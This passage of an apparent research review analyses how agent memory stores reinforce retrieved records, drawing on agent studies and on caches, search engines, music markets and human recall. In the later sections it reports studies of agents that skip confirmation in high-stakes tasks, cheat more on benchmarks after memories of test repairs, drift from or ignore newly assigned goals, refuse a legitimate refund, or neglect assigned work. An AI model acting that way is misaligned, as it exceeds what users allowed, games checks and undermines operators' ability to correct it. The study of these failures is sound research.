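Li and colleagues conclude that read-only access does not cause the effect, but their comparison before the correction could hardly have shown otherwise. In the examples, the first search returned four records and ranked the planted one first. The weights for the four ranks are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, which add up to 2.56, so a single record in first place has a density of at most 1/2.56 = 0.39. This is the value reported for three of the systems. Six more retrievals could not have raised it, even in a system that strongly favors records it has already retrieved.

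The comparison after the correction is a better test, because if reading had strengthened the planted record, that record might have outranked the new one. The results were again the same whether the planted record had been read or only stored once. Probably none of the four systems, as configured, used access history in ranking. This fits Mem0's default, which leaves Memory Decay off. For the other three, the only evidence is that reading did not change the results.

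If so, the experiment provides no evidence about designs that do reward retrieval. In Mem0's penicillin test, run with Memory Decay on, searches alone displaced the more relevant memory, which is a counterexample to the general claim.

### Allowing one record per source

If copies cause the problem, a natural remedy is to count all copies of a record as one. Li and colleagues label each record with its source, and every copy inherits the label of the record it came from. Their program puts at most one record per source into the model's context. When choosing that record, it subtracts points for past writes and retrievals, whereas reinforcement would add them.

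Used alone, this rule made answers much worse. The table shows how the researchers built up the full remedy.

| Version | Correct answers | Answers that repeated the planted one |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| One record per source | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Exclude records that the correction replaced | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Both rules | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Both rules, plus verified evidence | 91.2% | 3.1% |
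| The same, plus a final check of the answer | 92.0% | 2.8% |

The figure with no remedy is higher than the 64–68% above because, in each system, it is the average of the read-only and write-back results.

Limiting each source to one record still leaves one copy of the wrong answer in the context, and the researchers note that it can also remove useful material. Excluding outdated records nearly eliminated the planted answers but did not supply the right ones. Most of the improvement came from adding verified evidence, which in this benchmark was the correct answer. The final check could also replace the model's draft with a short passage from that evidence.

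The remedy therefore depends on having a reliable correction. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. It also lowered accuracy in travel planning, from 78.5% to 69.0%, because the agent had not been repeating old answers there and the filter only removed useful context. In shopping, where the agent had repeated old answers in 30.5% of cases, the remedy raised accuracy from 61% to 87%.

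The program also needs information about where each record came from, which the benchmark supplied. In ordinary use, a summary may draw on several sources, and an agent may restate an old claim without linking to the record it read.

### Errors that return through the agent's own work

In the Memory Echo experiment, a fixed procedure made the copies. An agent can also spread an old claim itself by acting on a record and saving the result.

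*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* models such a loop for an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieves the four most similar past attempts, along with its own verdicts on whether they were right. It then saves the new attempt with a new verdict. Retrieval depends only on similarity, so a favourable verdict doesn't make an attempt more likely to be retrieved. The feedback would instead come from the agent relying on wrong attempts that it had marked as right, which would lead it to make more mistakes and mark some of those as right too.

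Let *p* be the share of trusted attempts that are actually wrong. The model sets the agent's error rate at

*e* = 0.32 + 0.38*p*

where 0.38 is the measured coupling between wrong memories and new errors. The agent marked 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right answers as right. The share of newly trusted attempts that are wrong is therefore

0.76*e* / (0.76*e* + 0.90(1 − *e*))

With no feedback, *e* is 0.32 and this share is 0.28. Putting 0.28 back into the first equation as *p* raises the share to 0.39, and further rounds give 0.43 and 0.44 before it settles at 0.45. The observed share was 0.42. According to the paper, the loop made the memory about 1.6 times as corrupted as it would otherwise have been. Only a stronger coupling than this one would drive the store towards being entirely wrong.

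However, the paper's other results weaken this comparison. The same agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If it had judged its own answers as leniently, the formula would give a share of 0.43 even without a loop. The figure of 0.28 relies on an error rate of 0.32, which comes from tasks where the agent happened to retrieve sound memories. Those tasks may have been easier, even within the same difficulty level.

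An intervention gives better evidence that misplaced trust does harm. The researchers used automatic checks to find suspicious attempts, such as queries that failed to run or returned nothing, and marked them as untrustworthy. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%. The agent scored 52.4% without memory, so even the uncorrected memory helped.

### Saving lessons or saving what happened

The kind of record an agent writes also matters. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, had agents practise household tasks, online shopping and science experiments in text-based simulations. After ten rounds of practice, they tested the agents on new tasks with three language models. Some agents stored transcripts of their attempts, some stored lessons a model had drawn from the transcripts, and some stored both.

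Average success was 53.5% with transcripts, 49.0% with lessons and 49.3% with both. A simple agent without memory averaged 40.6%. Stored lessons therefore helped overall, but less than the transcripts they came from.

Wang and colleagues' own design keeps the transcripts and draws new lessons from them when a task seems to need them. It discards the lessons afterwards. This raised average success to 59.9%. They also tested a version that saved the lessons for later use:

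| Model and task | Lessons discarded | Lessons saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

They explain this as a cycle in which a wrong lesson influences an attempt, the agent saves a transcript of that attempt, and a model later draws the same wrong lesson from the transcript. Deleting the original lesson would not stop the cycle, because the transcript remains. Discarding every lesson does not fully stop it either, since a temporary lesson can also influence a transcript.

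The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Saved lessons might instead do harm because they suit earlier tasks better than the current one. The researchers found associations between earlier and later lessons, but they say these do not identify a causal effect. It is also impossible to tell from a lower success rate whether a few early lessons accounted for most of the retrievals.

### A loop that runs through the user

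*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), a study of privacy, provides the strongest evidence that write-back can reinforce itself. The researchers simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes such as age, occupation and health insurance. Each user had 80 conversations with a support agent, and the program saved a summary of each one.

When the agent could read these summaries, 38% of its responses mentioned something about the user that came only from an earlier session. It often assumed the information was correct instead of asking about it. Users confirmed it or didn't object, and the next summary recorded it again. Vague hints could end up stored as definite facts.

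To test whether the loop reinforced itself, the researchers paused it after session 40 and randomly divided the attributes into groups. For the next ten sessions, they removed every mention of one group from the agent's responses and left another group alone. Users stated 58 of every 1,000 attributes for the first time in the untouched group, compared with 37 of every 1,000 in the group without mentions. This reduction was 2.3 times what the researchers predicted from a mention's effect on the user's next message alone, so a mention must also have made later mentions and disclosures more likely. The gap between the observed and predicted reductions widened over the ten sessions.

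This is stronger evidence than a correlation between old and new records, because the researchers broke the loop for randomly chosen attributes and observed what changed. It also shows that a loop can occur without a ranking rule, since the agent in the main experiment received every earlier summary and no record displaced another from the context. When the program instead retrieved summaries by relevance, memory still increased what the records revealed, but by less.

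A limit of one record per source could miss this kind of repetition. When a user confirms what the agent said, the confirmation looks like new evidence, although the agent prompted it. A user's silence can have a similar effect. The instructions were to record only what the user said, but the summaries also included claims that the agent had introduced and the user had not corrected. Wrong claims could survive this way too.

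The most effective remedy changed the agent's responses rather than its memory store. The researchers told the agent not to state or assume personal attributes unless the user raised them. This reduced what could be inferred from the records to about the level seen without memory, while keeping most of the improvement in response quality.

### Does the content matter more than the search?

Agents tend to imitate the examples they retrieve, so biased records might influence a later agent no matter how the program searches them. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested this by generating four answers to each task and storing the one preferred by an evaluator that favoured long answers. A second agent then used these records.

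The bias carried over in an older DeepSeek model but not in a newer one or, in a single exploratory run, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for citing authorities did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs.

Liu also tried to separate the effects of content and search. In one version, the program chose records from the biased store at random. In another, it searched normally, but a language model had rewritten the records to remove the bias. Liu states in the introduction that content dominates, but describes the two effects in the detailed results as comparable, with the effect of content slightly larger, so the evidence that content matters more is weak. The experiment also covers only one transfer from one agent to another, so it cannot show whether a bias would grow over repeated rounds of write-back.

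### When saving past searches helps

Write-back can also make good evidence easier to find. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent sometimes finds the right evidence only after several rounds of searching. If the agent saves the query with that evidence, it can find the evidence immediately when a similar query comes up.

The experiments tested three memory systems on PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark about the preferences of simulated users. In a separate version, each system could search the original conversations as well as its own memories.

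| System | Correct answers, original version | With past queries and evidence saved | With the original conversations also searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 46.7% | 46.8% | 49.6% |
| MemoryOS | 48.2% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| Mem-T | 42.1% | 45.7% | 49.0% |

Over 934 questions, saving past searches produced about 34 more correct answers in Mem-T, and about one and eight more in the other two systems. Only the gain in Mem-T is large enough to be of much interest. Searching the original conversations helped more in all three systems.

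That fits the study's broader finding that processing memories often loses information or makes it harder to find. On LongMemEval, all eleven memory systems scored below a program that only searched the original conversations, with at most one follow-up search. Wang and colleagues similarly found that transcripts were more useful than the lessons drawn from them.

The gains from saving past searches do not contradict the Memory Echo results, because He and colleagues did not plant wrong answers or add later corrections. A saved query closely matches similar future questions, as the copies in the Memory Echo experiment did. This helped in the test by He and colleagues, but if the evidence stored with the query went out of date, it might be hard to displace with a correction.

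## Evidence from caches, search engines, cultural markets and human recall

Some older systems that favour what people used before have run much longer than most tests of agent memory, and in one case researchers reran the same history many times. All of these systems differ from a memory store in ways that limit the comparison.

### Caches and items that used to be popular

A computer cache is a small, fast store of copies. When a program requests an item that isn't in the cache, the computer fetches it from slower storage and, if the cache is full, discards something to make room. Least-recently-used (LRU) eviction, the cache equivalent of a clock reset, discards the item that has been idle longest. Least-frequently-used (LFU) eviction discards the item with the lowest access count.

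*TinyLFU* (2015) describes a version of LFU that counts requests only for items in the cache and always admits the newest item. This version reacts slowly when demand changes. Suppose a cache has three places, and two hold items that programs requested 1,000 and 800 times but no longer need. Programs now request two new items, X and Y, in turn. Each replaces the other in the third place and erases its count, so neither is ever in the cache when requested. LRU would discard one of the old items at the first request for Y, and then keep both X and Y.

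The usual remedy is to age the counts. According to *TinyLFU*, a cache can limit the highest count and occasionally divide all counts by a fixed number. *Limited Associativity Caching in the Data Plane* (2022) describes a design that halves every count after a set number of requests, so that once-popular items don't keep their places. Suppose an old item has a count of 1,000 and no further requests, while a new one gets ten requests per period. If the cache keeps both counts without aging them, the new item needs 100 periods to catch up. If it halves the counts after each period, the new item overtakes the old one in the seventh.

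Some memory systems already give less weight to old accesses. FadeMem lets the value of each past access fade, and Mem0 keeps only the 20 most recent accesses. The Rust function on docs.rs gives a bonus for past retrievals that never fades, so it has the same weakness as LFU without aging.

Ageing is less effective in a memory store than in a cache. A request to a cache specifies an item whether or not the cache holds it, so a new item can attract requests from the start. A query to a memory store doesn't specify a record, so the ranking determines which one is retrieved. If an old record ranks first because of its count, each retrieval raises the count again. With ten retrievals per period and the count halved between periods, the count settles between 10 and 20 instead of falling to zero. Ageing therefore removes the advantage of records that the program has stopped retrieving, but only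 limits the advantage of those it still retrieves. The limit can still matter, because with a bonus of 0.1 × ln(1 + *count*), a count of 20 adds 0.30 to a record's score, while a count of 1,000 would add 0.69.

Discarding the wrong item from a cache also does less harm than deleting the wrong memory, because the computer can fetch the item again from slower storage, while the memory may have no other copy.

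### Search engines and the variety of queries

A search engine is closer to a memory store because its ranking influences which pages people find. Google's original ranking relied heavily on PageRank, which scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it. If people mostly find highly ranked pages and then link to them, those pages rise further.

*Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity* (Cho and Roy, 2004) compared two downloads of 154 websites, made seven months apart, and counted the links to the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained over 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none. This is clear evidence of concentration, but it doesn't show that search engines caused it, since popular pages might have gained most of the links without them.

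To estimate the effect of search, Cho and Roy compared two models. In one, people find pages by following links at random, and visits to a page are proportional to its popularity. In the other, people use a search engine that always returns the same pages in order of popularity. Data on clicks suggested that visits fall with a page's position as *rank*^(−3/2), and data on PageRank suggested that rank depends on popularity in the same way. Combining the two gives

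visits ∝ (*popularity*^(−3/2))^(−3/2) = *popularity*^(9/4)

When people use search, a page with a popularity of 0.9 gets 140 times as many visits as one with a popularity of 0.1, compared with nine times as many when they follow links. A new page that nearly every visitor likes takes 25 units of time to become popular through links and 1,650 through search, which is 66 times as long. Even this pessimistic model therefore predicts a very long delay rather than permanent exclusion.

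Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues compared such predictions with actual traffic in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006). For 28,164 sites, they collected the number of incoming links and the traffic from people who had installed a browser toolbar. The table shows how much more traffic a site should get if it has ten times as many links as another.

| Source of the estimate | Traffic grows as links to the power | Traffic with ten times the links |
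|---|---|---|
| People only follow links | 1 | 10 times |
| Search model, with exponents measured by Fortunato and colleagues | 1.8 | 63 times |
| Search model, with Cho and Roy's exponents | 2.25 | 178 times |
| Observed over part of the range | about 0.8 | about 6 times |

Popular sites received less traffic than either search model predicted, and less than they would have received if people had only followed links.

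The two studies make different assumptions about what a query returns. Cho and Roy use a fixed list of results, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for searching in general, and suggest thinking of it as the results for one particular query, such as "XML". Fortunato and colleagues point out that people search for many different things, and that most queries match only a tiny part of the web. In their data, clicks fall with position as *rank*^(−1.6), so the first result would get about 63,000 times as many clicks as the last if a query returned 1,000 pages, but only about 40 times as many if it returned ten. An obscure page can even come first for a narrow query that the popular pages don't match.

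They also calculated that if every page has the same chance *h* of matching a query, the 1/*h* most popular pages get roughly equal traffic, because a page in that group is usually the most popular result for the queries it matches. If *h* is one in 1,000, for example, the 1,000 most popular pages get about the same traffic. A simulation based on the number of results for 200,000 real queries closely matched the observed traffic.

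This is good evidence that search did not produce the predicted runaway concentration, but weaker evidence that the variety of queries was the reason. The traffic figures covered only three months, so they can't show whether new sites overtook old ones, and toolbar users may not have been typical. Fortunato and colleagues also mention other explanations, such as people being less inclined to link to already popular sites. But McCurley likewise concluded in *Income Inequality in the Attention Economy* that search engines spread attention more evenly than surfing does, although attention was highly concentrated overall and becoming slightly more so.

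The outcome for an agent should therefore depend on the queries its work produces. If the museum's agent deals with bookings, calendar faults and slow pages, its queries resemble those in the model by Fortunato and colleagues. If it gets the same question about the ticket page every day, it is closer to the "XML" case, and a memory's early lead would be harder to overcome.

Varied queries may protect a memory store less well than they protect the web. The calculation assumes that popular pages are no more likely than others to match a query. A broadly worded record in a memory store breaks this assumption. Embedding search also gives every record some similarity to the query, so a large enough bonus can bring in a record that hardly matches.

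Popularity is an especially poor guide to new items. Pandey, Roy and colleagues note in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* that popularity and quality are very weakly correlated for new pages with few visits or links. They propose partly randomising search results, which would serve the same purpose as MEMOIR's exploration bonus.

### Luck and quality in cultural markets

An agent's log shows only one history, so an investigator can't tell whether a frequently retrieved record was better or just lucky early on. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem for music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. Their website let 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

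Some participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used this group's downloads to measure each song's quality. They assigned the remaining participants to one of eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. If a song did well in one world and badly in another, its quality could not explain the difference. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group.

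In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions. In the second, the worlds listed them in order of downloads, which is closer to how a memory store uses access counts. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's share varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues found that both effects were stronger when the list was sorted. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports similar results with 2,930 mostly older participants.

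These experiments show that popularity information can turn early luck into an advantage, but it is less clear whether the advantage lasts. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) divided the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and measured how strongly each half correlated with the songs' quality. The table gives the average correlation across the eight worlds and the correlation for an equal-sized sample from the independent group.

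| Experiment | Earlier downloads | Later downloads | Independent group, later downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sorted by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the other, which used sorted lists, it fell from 0.52 to 0.46. By the second half, the effect of early luck had almost disappeared with random positions but had only shrunk with sorted lists. The experiments may have been too short to settle the matter, because each world recorded only about 20 downloads per song.

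van de Rijt also gives a condition for lasting dominance. A worse option can keep its share only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as that share. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd, 55% choose A. The overall share falls to 75%, so only 45% of the following group choose A, and its lead continues to shrink. Popularity has to influence people very strongly for A to stay ahead.

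A later experiment on the same website tested this more severely. Partway through, the researchers reversed the download counts in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom with the lowest count. The reversal favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs that swapped counts. Van de Rijt reanalysed the data and found that the better song gained ground in all 20. He then ran longer sequences of choices between pairs of pictures, songs or texts. Each sequence started with a false lead for the less preferred option, and the preferred one eventually took the lead every time. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, also report experimental evidence that social influence need not make success unpredictable.

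However, this argument assumes that people can still reach the unpopular options, and van de Rijt explicitly sets aside cases such as limited shelf space. Top-*k* retrieval resembles those cases because the model never reads a record that ranks below *k*, whereas a visitor to the music site could scroll down and find a good song at the bottom of the list.

People in cultural markets also make new things from what they find, much as an agent writes new records after reading old ones. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, with 1,008 participants and 128 separate markets, each starting from one small black-and-white image. Participants took turns choosing one of the latest 12 images in a market, changing 1 to 24 of its 256 pixels, and adding the result. In half of the markets, they could also see how often earlier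 participants had chosen each image.

Showing this information raised the Gini coefficient of participants' image choices from 0.61 to 0.69. It also made the images in a market more alike and made the starting conditions influence later images for longer. Participants could see only the latest 12 images, so an early image could last only through edited copies. A deleted record in a memory store can last in the same way.

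The effect was modest, though, because choices were already very unequal without popularity information. The loss of quality may also have been temporary. Other people rated the images from the first 48 rounds as less attractive and creative when participants had seen the counts, but this difference shrank or reversed in the last 12 rounds. Gautheron and colleagues estimate that following popularity mostly replaced random choices, while choices based on the images themselves remained about as common. If the same happened in a memory store, favoring popular memories would mainly reduce exploration.

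### How recall affects human memory

Designers often justify retrieval reinforcement by comparing it to human memory. The comparison has some basis, because recalling something makes it easier to recall later (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006, cited in Storm, Bjork and Bjork, 2012). But recall can also make competing memories harder to retrieve.

Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, demonstrated this second effect. Participants studied words from eight categories, such as fruit, then repeatedly practised recalling half of the words from four of the categories, using prompts such as "Fruit Or" for "orange". This practice impaired their later recall of the other words in those four categories. Someone who had practised "orange" might find it harder to recall a fruit they had studied but not practised.

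Storm and colleagues found that the effect could last for a week, but that it disappeared if participants occasionally saw the unpractised words again during practice.

In a memory store, retrieving one record doesn't weaken the others unless a designer adds a rule to do so. However, strengthening some records lowers the ranking of others that match the same queries. In the museum's store, frequent retrieval of A and C would put E at a disadvantage, because all three concern the ticket page, but it would hardly affect B, which concerns the server. Seeing a word again helps people relearn it, but re-exposure may not work as easily in a memory store, because a neglected record gains strength only if the program counts the new exposure as a retrieval.

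### When past use predicts future need

The best argument for reinforcing memories when they are retrieved is still Anderson and Schooler's finding that frequently and recently used items are more likely to be needed again. However, their data appear to justify a different kind of reinforcement from the rules many agent systems use.

One difference is that most agent systems use an exponential forgetting curve, which didn't fit data from newspaper headlines. The odds that a word would appear in a headline fell as a power of the time since its last appearance, with an exponent of −0.73. A wait ten times as long divided the odds by 5.4, whether it grew from 2 days to 20 or from 5 to 50. With a half-life of one week, an exponential score falls by a factor of 6 between day 2 and day 20, but by a factor of 86 between day 5 and day 50. Such a rule may undervalue records that have been idle for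 a long time and so give too much weight to recent retrievals.

The timing of past uses also matters. Anderson and Schooler looked at words that had appeared in headlines on exactly two of the previous 100 days. If the two appearances were at least ten days apart, a tenfold increase in the time since the last one reduced the odds of another by about 37%. If they were closer together, the same increase reduced the odds by about 68%. Their explanation is that items differ in how quickly they rise and fall in importance. A cluster of uses long ago probably means that an item mattered briefly and no longer does.

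This counts against rules such as NMAFC's, which ignore the spacing between past retrievals. If the museum's agent retrieved record A nine times in its first week and then stopped, the high count would be a poor reason to expect the agent to need the record a year later. FadeMem's rule, which takes spacing into account, fits the data better.

Past use also predicts future use less reliably when new needs keep arising. Anderson and Schooler found that past frequency overestimated future use in speech to children but not in headlines. They attribute this to new words appearing more often in the speech, which left a smaller share of future use for the old ones. An agent whose work keeps changing should presumably give less weight to its access counts.

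According to *Recency and Context*, the odds that a memory is needed depend both on its past use and on how closely the present context resembles those in which it was needed before. A single access count leaves out context. This may be why, in Hu and colleagues' tests of AMIE, a retrieval history worked better for questions of the same category as those that had produced it. A program could keep separate counts for different kinds of query. Record A would then get no bonus from its many retrievals for page speed questions when someone asked about the booking form.

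## What an early aim would need in order to persist

Suppose an agent manages a small company's booking service. In its first week, the operator tells it to "keep this service's costs below last year's", and the program saves the instruction as a memory record instead of adding it to the permanent prompt. Two years later, the company would pay more for a faster service, but the agent still chooses the cheapest options. Retrieval reinforcement could explain this only if several things had happened during those two years.

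| Step | In the example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The program saves the aim as a record | A summary leaves it out |
| Matching | Queries about servers, backups and e-mail retrieve the aim | The queries have nothing to do with money |
| Strengthening | Each retrieval makes another more likely | The store ignores past retrievals |
| Acting | The agent chooses a cheaper server | The model reads the aim and disregards it |
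| Write-back | The agent saves a note that the cheaper server kept costs down | The note doesn't mention costs |
| Surviving correction | The agent keeps economising after the company changes its policy | The program replaces the old aim, or the model follows the new one |

Researchers have tested most of these steps, but separately, and often with facts instead of aims.

### How many queries the aim matches

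This aim doesn't end when the agent achieves it. If the agent reduces the service's costs from €12,000 to €10,000 in the first year, the same sentence implies a limit of €10,000 in the second. If the record said "below €12,000 in 2026" instead, the date would at least show how old the aim was.

An aim can be relevant to many decisions without resembling the queries that lead to them. Cost can matter both when the agent chooses a database and when it fixes a booking form that fails on older phones, but a message reporting the broken form has little in common with a sentence about costs. An embedding search might therefore not return the aim, even if the agent's fix turned out to be expensive. The search would be more likely to return it if the program added the agent's current subgoal to each query and that subgoal already concerned saving money.

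The model may also apply an instruction more widely than the user intended. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared six frontier models with and without memories of earlier sessions. When users had asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents later skipped it in simulated tasks where mistakes would be serious. Agents overgeneralised both when they wrote the memories and when they acted on them. The booking agent might similarly record that the operator prefers cheap options, and this memory would match more queries than the original instruction. More capable models are not necessarily better at avoiding this. Memories of legitimate repairs to outdated software tests made agents cheat more on a later benchmark, and the increase was larger for stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models.

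### Breadth and an early start

In the survival model described earlier, each retrieval adds one day to a record's strength, and the program deletes a record that goes too long without being retrieved. The chance that a record lasts forever depends heavily on how often queries match it.

| Average time between retrievals | Chance that the program never deletes the record |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 89% |
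| 2 days | 59% |
| 4 days | 19% |
| 10 days | 0.4% |
| 20 days | 0.0005% |

If queries retrieve the cost aim every two days on average, it has a 59% chance of lasting. A narrow fact, such as which company registered the service's web address, might come up every 20 days. Its chance of lasting is about five in a million, even if the program recorded it in the first week.

Resetting a record's recency clock at each retrieval also favours broad aims, though less strongly. With the decay factor in *Generative Agents*, a record keeps 79% of its recency score two days after its last retrieval and 9% after 20 days.

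Being early can still help if it brings a burst of retrievals. Suppose the agent's first project needs the narrow fact 24 times within a few days. The record's strength rises to 25 days, which gives it a 59% chance of lasting even if queries then retrieve it only every 20 days. A rule like FadeMem's, which gives less credit for retrievals close together, would reduce this advantage.

An early start also helps if the store later becomes crowded. Suppose queries retrieve the cost aim every two days until it has 24 retrievals, and then competition from newer records reduces this to once every 20 days. Its overall chance of lasting is 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35%. If the same aim were written after the store had filled up, it would be retrieved every 20 days from the start, and its chance of lasting would be five in a million. Age can therefore matter a great deal when competition increases sharply,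 although breadth matters more while competition stays roughly constant.

These figures depend on a rule that strengthens records quickly and deletes weak ones permanently. Under *SuperLocalMemory*'s slower rule, a record retrieved every two days would also eventually reach the "forgotten" state. In a store that never deletes anything, the narrow fact would remain available, and breadth would affect only how often the model read each record.

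### Reading an aim without acting on it

An agent may retrieve a record without using it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents acted on facts from earlier sessions. In the hardest tasks, an agent learned a fact, such as an agreed refund, received a revised value in a later session, and then had to act on the latest value. With embedding search, the latest value reached the model in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

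The true rate is probably somewhat lower. A program counted a value as used if it appeared in the agent's tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. When a person checked 100 episodes, the program had missed seven in which the agent used the value, and had never counted an unused value as used. The main experiments also used GPT-4.1 mini, which is well behind current models.

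If agents ignored aims at the same rate, the feedback loop would slow but not necessarily stop. A record retrieved every two days reaches the model about 180 times a year, so an agent that followed it 55% of the time would still do so about 100 times. Mem0 and NMAFC would also keep strengthening the record, because they do so at every retrieval, but a system that strengthens records only after useful retrievals would not.

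There is also evidence of this problem outside benchmarks. Helwig's *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes eight months of work on a large research program, done almost entirely through a coding agent. Early in the project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed in three sessions in a row, even though the component's design documents were in its context each time.

Helwig's experience also suggests that an aim that appeared with almost every query might lose its influence. The memory system once showed a warning about outdated claims on roughly four in five prompts that involved building, investigating or making a decision. The warning was so rarely useful that readers tended to skim past it. However, the full data behind the four-in-five figure no longer exist, and Helwig is more confident that people skim such warnings than that models do.

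### When a new aim replaces the old one

Research on conflicting aims mostly concerns goal drift, in which an agent moves away from the goal in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context). Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the agents' permanent goal was to minimise emissions, but they first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size.

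The longer this temporary phase lasted, the more trouble most agents had leaving it behind. GPT-4o mini showed substantial drift after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with a temporary phase of 64 steps.

Agents drifted more through inaction than through action. They often returned to buying low-emission stocks but kept high-emission ones from the temporary phase, despite instructions to sell them. The booking agent might likewise stop looking for savings when the company lifts its cost limit, but leave the slow server and infrequent backups in place. The old aim would then still affect customers even if the agent never retrieved it again.

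Arike and colleagues suspected that agents drifted because they copied the pattern of their earlier actions. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past responses with nonsense, longer sequences produced more drift. This supports the copying explanation, although most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. Copying also fits the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues observed. An early aim could therefore persist through records of past actions even if none of them stated it.

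*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation to test newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models kept to their assigned goal for 30 steps despite news and messages urging them towards another. Several did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from the goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from such a history, so the effect depends on the task.

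In the experiment closest to the booking example, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead, and let the agent continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

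An agent with a history of pursuing one goal therefore does not always switch when a new system prompt gives it another. But this was a hard test in some respects, because the agents had their entire history in context and received no notice that the goal had changed. A memory store would return only part of that history, and an operator would probably announce a new policy.

Researchers also lack a general criterion for distinguishing goal drift from reasonable adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). The paper also reports that agents can complete many tasks and still adapt slowly when a user changes the objective during a conversation. Success rates alone could therefore hide the influence of an old aim.

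### Whether a correction reaches the model

The design of the store affects how well a correction works. Mishra and Mishra found that agents using embedding search completed 30% to 95% of tasks with updated facts, depending on the model and the type of work. Results were more consistent when a language model rewrote a summary after each session (80–100%) or when the program overwrote old entries in a structured list of facts (70–100%). Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern in a smaller test, completing 75% of tasks with embedding search and 100% with each of the other two methods.

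Embedding search often returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was current. Agents sometimes averaged them, asked the user, or chose the old one. In some of the episodes where an agent ignored the correct value, it was therefore following an outdated record. This makes the 45% figure ambiguous evidence about early aims, because agents may disregard an old aim but may also disregard its replacement.

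Combining the two kinds of store did not solve the problem. In the initial experiments, adding embedding search to a structured list made it do worse on updated facts, because the search brought back values that the list had already replaced. In the booking example, a program could overwrite the cost limit and still retrieve the agent's old notes about cheap servers. The Memory Echo experiment showed that copies of an old claim can crowd out a correction.

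A model could interrupt the loop by checking where an instruction came from. In Mishra and Mishra's tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes recalled the right refund but refused to pay it, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages confirming what the user had said. With the full history available, it completed 75% of the tasks, while the three main models completed all of them. Such caution would make an agent less likely to treat its own notes as new support for an old aim, but it could also make the agent reject a genuine correction. The finding comes from a single small test.

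Helwig's memory system shows recent corrections at the start of a session instead of relying on queries to retrieve them. It rotates the corrections so that the same few do not take up all the space.

Clear corrections can work quickly even when an error has spread widely. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* describes a group of agents that long believed only administrators could publish their websites, until one agent discovered otherwise and an organiser confirmed it. The agents immediately published a website that had been waiting and corrected 18 files within hours, although one agent needed seven sessions to submit a single change. A language model wrote this account, so some details may be inaccurate. The agents could also test their factual belief, whereas the booking agent cannot discover by experiment that the company no longer cares about costs.

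### What long-running agents have done

The agents in that account belong to AI Village, a project that gives models their own computers, persistent memory and open-ended goals. Between April and December 2025, it ran 19 models on 16 goals. During a competition to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a software fault. The organisers ask whether a fresh copy would have developed the same expectation, but they cannot tell because they ran only one copy of each model.

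Some agents in the project also neglected the goals the organisers had assigned. GPT-5 and o3 spent weeks on spreadsheets instead. This could be an old aim persisting, but it could equally be a general tendency of those models. GPT-5.2 had not shown the same habit by the end of the year, which suggests the model is at least part of the cause.

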